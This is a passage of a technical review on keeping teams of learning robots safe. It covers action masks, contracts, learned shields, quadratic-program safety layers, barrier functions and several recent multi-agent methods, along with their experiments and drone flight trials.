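The certified contracts are all safe, but the agents don't know in advance which will earn the most. Adalat and colleagues therefore have the team try them out. The team trains under one contract for a block of episodes and records its average return. Once it has tried every contract, it picks the one with the highest score:

average recent return + β · √( log(1 + N) / N_C ).

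N_C is the number of blocks under contract C, N is the sum of these counts (or 1 if the sum is less than 1), and β sets how strongly the score favours contracts with little recent data. Old blocks gradually lose weight because the agents keep learning, so a contract that once did badly may now do well.

This gives the two cars a safe way out of their trap. Suppose each episode lasts ten steps and the library contains the contracts "car 1 always waits" and "car 2 always waits". The first earns 10 per episode, and the second earns 20 once car 1 has learned to go. The team starts with the first contract, tries the second in a later block, and finds that it earns more. Neither car has to go while the other might also go. With β = 1 and a 5% loss of weight per block, both used in the paper, the team would recheck the worse contract about once every 70 blocks, which would lower its average return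 by less than 1%.

Adalat and colleagues don't prove that this selection finds the best contract. If car 1 hasn't yet learned to go, the better contract may earn nothing in its first block, and the team then has to rely on β to return to it later.

The experiments compared 15 algorithms, with three training runs of a million steps for each setting. One baseline, Shielded-Joint-PPO, used a central controller and a central shield. Agents with contracts earned higher returns than agents with masks that are safe whatever teammates do, in the environments where such masks were usable, and came close to the central controller's returns. Contracts also made decentralised shielding possible in Connector, Pressure Plate and RWARE, where any such masks that enforced the safety rule would have kept the agents from their task or left them with no permitted action.

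These results are promising, but performing nearly as well as a central controller doesn't prove that a team has reached the best safe return. The central controller may also fall short of it, because it too has to learn and must choose among all joint actions.

### Masks learned from accidents

All these methods need a model of the environment and a safety rule. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Melcer, Amato and Tripakis tried to learn the masks without either. The agents' only safety information is a signal they receive after taking an unsafe joint action.

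For each agent i, a neural network learns a score F_i(s, a_i) between 0 and 1, and the agent's mask contains the actions that score above 0.5. The program combines these into a score for the joint action,

F(s, a) = max( D(s, a), min over i of F_i(s, a_i) ),

and trains it to be close to 1 for safe joint actions and close to 0 for unsafe ones. F can never be lower than the lowest individual score. If F is close to 0, at least one agent must therefore have a low score for its own action, and its mask excludes that action. D is another learned function, which allows F to be high for a safe joint action that the masks have to exclude, such as "only car 2 goes".

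In tests on a grid map and in a cooking game based on *Overcooked*, the number of unsafe actions per episode fell to zero during training. In the cooking game, the agents earned almost as much reward as unshielded agents. Agents that instead received a large penalty for collisions didn't learn to cook.

But the agents learned which actions were unsafe by taking them, so the method violates the ban during training. After training, the masks are safe only where the networks' scores are accurate. The method also requires that every agent see the full state and that every state have a safe joint action. The program always leaves each agent at least one action, so a robot already moving too fast to stop would still get an action marked as safe.

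### Lost messages and broken promises

Masks that agents calculate from their own observations keep working if communication fails. Melcer argues that even teams that can usually communicate need such a safe backup in case of hardware failure or interference.

Changing contracts does require communication. Adalat and colleagues have the agents agree on the next contract between episodes, and their proof assumes that every agent switches. If the cars switch from "car 1 always waits" to "car 2 always waits" and car 2 misses the message, both may go at the same time and collide.

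The cars can avoid this by giving up permissions before they take new ones. Car 2 stops going and then sends a confirmation, and car 1 starts going only after it receives it. If a message is lost, both cars may wait longer than necessary, but they never both have permission to go. This is harder with several states, because the team also has to remain in a state that both contracts cover. A team that works without episodes, such as a fleet of warehouse robots, would need to stop somewhere safe before it switches.

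An agent that breaks a promise is more dangerous than a lost message. Melcer and colleagues state that their method assumes all agents follow the protocol, and the other methods for calculating masks make the same assumption. Suppose car 2 has promised to wait but a fault makes it go. If car 1 always goes, the cars collide. If car 1 has also promised to wait, this one fault is harmless, but the team's intended return is 0.

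Designers can choose how much failure to allow for. If any one agent might fail, the masks must keep the team safe whatever that agent does, as long as the other agents stay within theirs. This rules out more joint actions, including every one that earns any reward at the junction.

A fixed order limits which agents a fault can affect. In the line of cars, the rear car's guarantee doesn't depend on any other car's promise. But if the rear car breaks its promise and hits the car in front, that car may no longer be able to keep its own promise, and the failure can spread up the line. When promises depend on each other, a single fault can leave every agent without a guarantee.

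Agents that notice a broken promise can switch to more cautious masks, but the switch may come too late. For example, if an agent steps off the pressure plate that holds a door open while the runner is beyond the door, the runner already has no way back.

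## How are teams of robots with continuous movement kept safe?

On a grid, an agent has five moves, and its mask can list the safe ones. A drone can choose any acceleration within its motors' limits, so it has too many options to list. Designers could restrict each drone to a fixed set of accelerations, but a finely spaced set gives a team too many joint actions to list, and a coarsely spaced set may leave out the only one that avoids a crash.

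Designers therefore describe the permitted actions with inequalities. For example, the single rule "brake at 2 m/s² or harder" permits infinitely many actions. When a robot proposes an action that breaks the rule, a program can calculate the nearest permitted action.

### The nearest permitted action

Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, add a central safety layer to a team of learning agents. Each constraint j requires c_j(x) ≤ C_j, where x is the state and c_j might measure how close two robots are. The layer predicts the effect of a joint action a with a linear approximation:

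c_j(next state) ≈ c_j(x) + g_j(x) · a.

Here g_j is a small neural network that estimates how strongly each part of the joint action affects the constraint. If the agents' policies propose the joint action a_prop, the layer solves

minimise ‖a − a_prop‖², subject to c_j(x) + g_j(x) · a ≤ C_j for every j.

This is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. It has exactly one solution whenever at least one joint action satisfies all the constraints. Suppose two approaching robots have to brake by at least 4 m/s² in total, and they propose 3 and 0. The total is 1 m/s² short, so the layer adds 0.5 to each, and they brake at 3.5 and 0.5.

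Like the central shield, the layer has no information about rewards, so the nearest safe action isn't always the best one. Suppose each car at the junction can choose any speed between 0 and 1, and the cars are safe as long as their speeds add up to at most 1. The team earns 2u₁ + u₂ per step, where u₁ and u₂ are the speeds of cars 1 and 2. If both cars propose full speed, the layer slows each to 0.5, and the team earns 1.5. The team would earn 2 if car 1 drove at full speed and car 2 stopped, which is the best safe choice.

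But the layer does let the cars escape their trap using only safe actions. Suppose car 2 proposes full speed and car 1 tries a low speed e. The layer slows both by e/2, so the team earns 1 + e/2, and car 1 learns to speed up. Once car 1 proposes full speed, the team earns more each time car 2 slows down, until its return reaches 2.

### When no action is good enough

The layer checks only one step ahead, so it may allow an action that leaves the robots moving too fast to stop. At a later step, the quadratic program may then have no solution, in which case the robots carry out their proposed actions uncorrected. This happens, for example, if the robots have to brake by 8 m/s² in total but can each manage only 3 m/s².

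Sheebaelhamd and colleagues therefore let the program break a constraint by an amount ε_j at a high price ρ:

minimise ‖a − a_prop‖² + ρ Σ_j ε_j, subject to c_j(x) + g_j(x) · a ≤ C_j + ε_j and ε_j ≥ 0.

In the example, both robots now brake as hard as they can and fall 2 short. If ρ is high enough, this soft version gives the same solution as the hard version whenever the hard version has one. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues set ρ to 1,000 by inspection.

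They tested both versions with three simulated agents that had to reach targets without colliding. In normal conditions, neither version allowed a collision during 8,000 training episodes or in the tests afterwards. They then made the task harder, either by disturbing the agents at random after every step or by starting some episodes in unsafe states. The table shows the average number of collisions over ten repetitions.

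| Condition | Stage | No layer | Hard version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe starts | Training | 174,267 | 27,210 | 3,977 |
| Unsafe starts | Testing | 1,387 | 137 | 53 |
| Disturbances | Training | 194,844 | 112,190 | 3,899 |
| Disturbances | Testing | 1,500 | 678 | 41 |

The hard version had no solution at some point in 21% of episodes with unsafe starts and 57% of those with disturbances. The soft version prevented about 98% of collisions in training, but about one collision still occurred every two episodes. With unsafe starts, the soft version scored −136, compared with −94 without a layer, so Sheebaelhamd and colleagues' conclusion that the layer doesn't reduce rewards holds for the disturbances but not for unsafe starts.

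The collision-free training in normal conditions excludes an earlier stage, when the agents moved at random without a layer so that the networks g_j could be trained. The published algorithm also adds exploration noise after the layer has corrected the action, so the agents may carry out an action that the layer has not checked.

### A limit on how fast danger may approach

A barrier function makes robots slow down before they get close to danger. It is a function h of the state that is non-negative where the system is safe, and the controller has to satisfy

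dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number. With α = 0.5 per second, h may fall by up to 5 per second when it is 10, but only by 0.5 per second when it is 1. At zero, it may not fall at all.

To see why h never becomes negative, multiply it by e^(αt) and differentiate:

d/dt [ e^(αt) h ] = e^(αt) (dh/dt + αh) ≥ 0.

The product h(t) · e^(αt) never falls below its starting value h(0), so h(t) ≥ h(0) · e^(−αt). If h starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative.

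Suppose two robots at positions p₁ and p₂ choose their velocities u₁ and u₂ directly and must stay at least D apart. A suitable barrier function is h = ‖p₁ − p₂‖² − D², and the condition becomes

2(p₁ − p₂) · (u₁ − u₂) ≥ −αh.

If two robots are 5 metres apart, D is 3 metres and α is 1, then h = 25 − 9 = 16. When they head straight for each other, the left side is −10 times their closing speed, so they may approach at up to 1.6 m/s.

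This condition ties the two velocities together. To let the robots act separately, designers can give each one half of the duty:

- Robot 1 must satisfy 2(p₁ − p₂) · u₁ ≥ −αh/2.
- Robot 2 must satisfy −2(p₁ − p₂) · u₂ ≥ −αh/2.

Adding these gives the original condition, so every combination of permitted velocities is safe, as with action masks. Each robot needs to know only the other's position. In the example, each may approach at up to 0.8 m/s. These limits rule out some safe velocities. If robot 2 stands still, robot 1 could safely approach at 1.6 m/s but is still limited to 0.8 m/s. If robot 2 is replaced by a pedestrian who might walk towards robot 1 at 1 m/s, robot 1 alone must ensure that the original condition holds, so it may approach at only 0.6 m/s.

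In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) tested hand-designed controllers that divide the duty in this way. With a small α, the robots rarely collided but often failed to reach their goals. With a larger α, they needed to brake harder than they were able to, and more of them collided.

### Where barrier functions fail

The proof assumes that the robots can always carry out the velocity that the condition requires. Real robots control their acceleration, which changes h only after it has changed their speed. Designers can account for this by including the braking distance in h. If both robots can brake at u_max and their closing speed is v, they need v²/(4u_max) metres to stop. They can therefore avoid each other as long as

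h = √( 4 · u_max · (distance − D) ) − v

is non-negative. With u_max = 1 m/s² and 9 metres to spare, for example, they may approach at up to 6 m/s. If each is moving at 3 m/s, each needs 4.5 metres to stop, which uses up exactly the 9 metres.

Even with this h, a robot with several neighbours may have no action that satisfies every condition. Earlier hand-designed controllers then make the robot brake as hard as it can. When Zhang and colleagues tested such a controller, nearly all robots avoided collisions, but many never reached their goals. They suspect the remaining collisions happened because the simulation ran in discrete time steps.

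Time steps matter because the proof assumes that the controller corrects the robots at every instant. With α = 5, the two robots 5 metres apart may approach at 8 m/s. In continuous time they would slow down at once, but if the controller acts only twice a second, they move 4 metres closer before the next correction. They are then 1 metre apart instead of the required 3. A condition for separate steps avoids this:

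h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · h(current state), with α between 0 and 1.

This keeps h non-negative from one step to the next, but does not guarantee that h stays non-negative between steps. It is also harder to enforce, because h at the next state may depend on the action in a complicated way, in which case the problem is no longer a quadratic program.

Robots can also block each other forever. Suppose two robots face each other and each needs to reach the other's position. Each proposes to move forward, but the nearest permitted action is to slow down, so both gradually stop. This deadlock is safe, but the team earns no more reward.

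The most serious failure occurs when every pair in a group of three or more robots can avoid a collision but the whole group cannot, as with the robot caught between two others in the corridor. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) shows this with three simulated air taxis, which cannot stop in mid-air. Researchers call such states leaky corners because they lie where the safe regions of two pairs overlap but outside the safe region of the whole group.

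Finding leaky corners requires a calculation for the whole group. The relative state of two air taxis has five variables, and a third taxi adds four more. If each variable can take 50 values, there are about 300 million combinations for two taxis and about 2 × 10^15 for three. Choi and colleagues needed up to an hour on a graphics processor to do the calculation for one pair.

### Learning a barrier from simulated collisions

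GCBF+ replaces the hand-designed barrier with a neural network that all the robots share. For each robot, the network calculates h from the robot's neighbours and nearby obstacles. It reduces a neighbour's weight as its distance approaches the sensing range, so h doesn't jump when a robot enters or leaves that range. Zhang and colleagues prove that if one such function satisfies the barrier condition for every robot in every state, it keeps a team of any size safe.

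A second network chooses the actions. It doesn't learn from rewards. A simple controller heads for the goal, and the network learns to change its actions as little as safety allows. Training repeats these steps:

1. The program runs the current policy in simulation. It labels a robot's situation safe if the robot avoids collisions for the next 32 steps (in most tasks), and unsafe if it is in a collision. It leaves all other situations unlabelled.
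2. It penalises the first network if h is negative in a safe situation, positive in an unsafe one, or falls faster than the barrier condition permits.
3. It solves a quadratic program for the whole team with the current h, and trains the second network to imitate the solution.

The robots therefore collide in simulation while they learn. Zhang and colleagues trained with 8 agents and tested with up to 1,024. In the largest test with obstacles, more than 98% of the 1,024 agents reached their goals without a collision. But when they packed over a thousand agents into a small area, they report only that the share of agents that never collided during a run stayed above 80%. At 80%, about 200 agents in a team of 1,024 would collide. Fewer agents also reached their goals as the crowd grew, because the simple controller can't resolve deadlocks.

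The theorem doesn't cover these runs because nobody has checked that the trained network satisfies the condition in every state. Zhang and colleagues say such a check is difficult, if not impossible.

### Learning without a model or a goal-seeking controller

GCBF+ needs a model of how the robots move and a controller that already steers them towards the goal. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) removes both requirements. Its method, DGPPO, has the team minimise a shared cost, which is the same as maximising a shared reward.

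DGPPO derives its barrier from the agents' current policy. For each state, a network learns the worst violation that would follow if the agents kept to that policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that this value satisfies the barrier condition for discrete time steps (with the sign reversed, because here a higher value is worse). The barrier changes as the policy improves.

At each step of training, the program checks whether an agent's action satisfied the condition. If it did, the agent learns from the team's reward; otherwise, the program ignores the reward and trains the agent only to reduce the violation. The program counts only violations, so satisfying the condition by a wide margin in one state can't offset a violation in another. It doubles the weight on violations halfway through training and again three quarters of the way through.

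Zhang and colleagues tested DGPPO on seven tasks in three simulators, mostly with three agents. Its safety rate was close to 100% on every task, and it performed the tasks better than any other method that was about as safe. It did about equally well with five and seven agents on the one task where they varied the team size. In another task, a hand-designed barrier lowered the safety rate by about 15%.

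When Choi and colleagues trained DGPPO with four simulated drones and tested it with eight, the drones were closer together than allowed in 9.1% of the recorded moments. DGPPO also learns from violations, so it doesn't satisfy the ban during training. Zhang and colleagues say that they haven't considered environments that respond at random, and that learning rarely satisfies the barrier condition in every state.

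### A budget instead of a price

Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, propose a different way to train for zero violations. As shown earlier, a multiplier can only rise when the limit is zero, and a very large one makes training unstable. Their method, Def-MARL, uses a budget z for the cost of the task instead. If J is a policy's cost and h its worst violation (negative if it always stays clear of danger), the method looks for the smallest z at which some policy satisfies

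max( h, J − z ) ≤ 0.

Suppose a fast policy has a cost of 5 and a worst violation of 0.2, while a careful one has a cost of 8 and a safety margin of 0.1. With a budget z of 6, the fast policy scores 0.2 and the careful one scores 2, so both fail. With a budget of 8, the careful policy scores 0 and passes. The fast policy fails at any budget because its violation stays at 0.2. Since z is subtracted from the cost and isn't a multiplier, a large z doesn't produce large, unstable updates.

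The agents train together for many different budgets. When they act, each one works out its own smallest safe budget, and Zhang and colleagues prove that this solves the team's problem. In eight simulated tasks, Def-MARL was as safe as the most conservative earlier method and performed as well as the most aggressive one, using the same settings in every task. But the training objective only discourages violations, so the agents can still commit them while they learn. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) extends the approach to continuous time and reports lower costs and better compliance with the constraints than earlier methods.

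### Avoiding crowds

If conflicts arise only when several robots meet, the robots can try to meet only in pairs. Choi and colleagues combine a calculated barrier for two robots with a policy that learns to avoid crowds. They calculate two safe regions for each pair, one that assumes both robots cooperate and a smaller one that assumes the other robot moves in the most dangerous way possible. A robot has no conflict if it is inside the first region with every neighbour and outside the second with at most one. It can then cooperate with that neighbour, while each of the others can avoid it whatever it does.

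The method has three layers:

1. The policy loses points when more than one other robot is within a certain range, in proportion to how close they are and how fast they are approaching.
2. Each robot picks the neighbour with the lowest barrier value, which is the most urgent danger.
3. A safety filter solves the quadratic program for that neighbour.

The guarantee covers only two robots at a time. A robot may be free of conflicts while its neighbours' manoeuvres interfere with one another. The method also does not protect the robots during training. The filter is off for the first half, and the required distance then grows from zero to its final value, because a strict filter at the start would discourage exploration.

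Choi and colleagues trained the policy with four agents. With eight simulated drones, it kept them all far enough apart and brought every drone to its goal in 25 episodes. A filter with a standard hand-designed barrier left the drones too close together in 8.8% of recorded moments.

Air taxis were harder. The table compares the full method with policies trained without the filter or without the penalty for crowding. In the table, "too close" means closer than the required distance, which is far larger than a taxi, so being too close doesn't imply a crash.

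| Scenario | Training | Average travel time | Moments too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 taxis merging | No filter, no penalty | 675.6 s | 0.055% |
| 8 taxis merging | Filter only | 617.9 s | 0.042% |
| 8 taxis merging | Full method | 450.5 s | 0.021% |
| 16 taxis crossing | No filter, no penalty | 987.4 s | 0.058% |
| 16 taxis crossing | Filter only | 780.5 s | 0.129% |
| 16 taxis crossing | Full method | 660.8 s | 0.056% |

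The full method made the taxis a third faster in both scenarios. It more than halved the violations when routes merged, but barely changed them when routes crossed.

### A fixed controller under a learned planner

*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) presents a method that also aims for safety during training. A learned policy gives each robot a nearby target every eight steps. A fixed, unlearned controller then steers the robot towards the target and handles safety, so random targets early in training shouldn't cause collisions.

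The controller uses each robot's margin m, which is how far the robot is from breaking a constraint after allowing for braking distance. It also keeps a second number μ that must always equal m. The combinations of state and μ for which this holds form a surface called the constraint manifold. The controller sets the rate at which μ changes, and that rate shrinks to zero as μ approaches zero, so μ never reaches zero. As long as the robot stays on the surface, m equals μ and so stays positive.

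To stay on the surface, the controller adds up three terms:

action = −J⁺ψ − λJ⁺c + B · u_target.

Here c = μ − m is the distance from the surface, and ψ is how fast c would change without any action. The matrix J describes how actions change c, and its pseudoinverse J⁺ converts a desired change in c into an action. The first term cancels this drift, and the second pulls the robot back if it has left the surface. The third moves it towards its target, but only in the directions, given by B, that don't affect c. The squared length of c therefore never grows, so a robot that starts on the surface stays there.

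This formula gives the action directly, without a quadratic program. Guo and colleagues estimate that training with it takes about 9 hours, compared with 137 hours on the same hardware for a controller that solves a quadratic program at every step.

The guarantee holds for each robot separately, and since every pair shares the same distance rule, it also covers the team. It requires several assumptions:

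- Time is continuous, and every robot starts on its surface.
- Each robot's action affects only its own motion.
- Each robot observes the positions and velocities of all relevant neighbours and obstacles.
- A permitted action that keeps the robot on the surface always exists.
- A robot never has more constraints at their limit than it has independent controls, which means at most two for a robot on a flat surface.

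The last two assumptions rule out the leaky corners and crowded encounters that make the problem hard. The third assumption may also be too weak. The margin depends on how fast two robots are approaching each other, so its rate of change depends on the neighbour's acceleration, which a robot can't work out from the neighbour's current position and velocity.

Guo and colleagues trained with three agents in six simulated tasks. The table compares the full method with two simpler versions. One heads straight for the goal without protection, and the other adds the fixed controller but not the learned planner. An agent succeeds if it reaches its goal and stays safe throughout.

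| Task | Safe, no protection | Safe, full method | Success, no planner | Success, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover all goals | 32.2% | 99.8% | 49.2% | 87.3% |
| Reach own goal | 62.4% | 99.7% | 71.0% | 71.9% |
| Form a line | 33.3% | 99.7% | 48.2% | 85.8% |
| Reach own goal, steering like a bicycle | 61.0% | 98.6% | 54.7% | 64.7% |
| Drones, simple model | 74.4% | 99.8% | 42.9% | 93.7% |
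| Drones, full model | 74.2% | 99.9% | 94.9% | 99.2% |

The learned planner helps most where robots without it get stuck. The method's safety rate stayed near 100% with up to 21 agents or obstacles, while the rates of the other methods, including DGPPO, fell sharply.

During training, the method was much safer than the methods it was compared with, which violated the constraints heavily at first. It still had violation rates of up to 2%, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the simulation's time steps, errors in estimating neighbours' states, and robots with too many constraints at once. The controller also considers only the three nearest neighbours and obstacles, so it provides no protection against a fourth. The rates are per agent, so in a team of three, a safety rate of 98.6% means that up to 4.2% of runs include an unsafe agent. The method hasn't been tested on real drones, and Guo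 and colleagues consider it unsuitable for tasks where robots have to push or carry things.

### What a flight without a collision can show

Three of these methods have controlled small research drones called Crazyflies in flight. With GCBF+, up to eight drones swapped places across a circle. Six drones repeated the swap 32 times without a collision, and made eight more successful flights around fixed obstacles. They also avoided an obstacle that a person moved at random, and four drones landed on moving ground robots.

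With Def-MARL, the drones completed two cooperative tasks with a 100% success and safety rate. In one, two drones took turns keeping a moving target in view. Controllers that planned several steps ahead got stuck or behaved unsafely on these tasks. Choi and colleagues flew three drones trained with the filter through two shared waypoints in 12.95 seconds. Drones trained without it took 25.29 seconds, because the filter kept one away from a waypoint during the flight and it had to make a second pass.

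These flights put only a loose limit on the risk of collision. If 8.9% of flights ended in a collision, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 32 flights, so the GCBF+ trials are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one collision in every 11 or 12 flights. The eight flights around obstacles are consistent with a rate of almost one in three. Zhang and colleagues also recorded the smallest distance between drones in each swap. This is more informative than a count of collisions, because a series of near misses would suggest that a collision is likely sooner or later.

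The calculation also assumes that later flights resemble the tested ones. In the GCBF+ trials, base stations around the flight area measured the drones' positions, a laptop calculated their accelerations, and the program simulated their obstacle sensors. Choi and colleagues likewise used a motion-capture system and one laptop for all three drones. The flights show that the controllers can work with real motors and small modelling errors, but not what happens when a drone has the wrong position for a neighbour or loses contact.

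A trial is better at exposing a false assumption than at proving safety, because one collision shows that a guarantee doesn't apply to the real robots. The GCBF+ drones and those of Choi and colleagues flew with policies that had finished training in simulation, so their flights provide no evidence about whether a team can learn safely in the real world.
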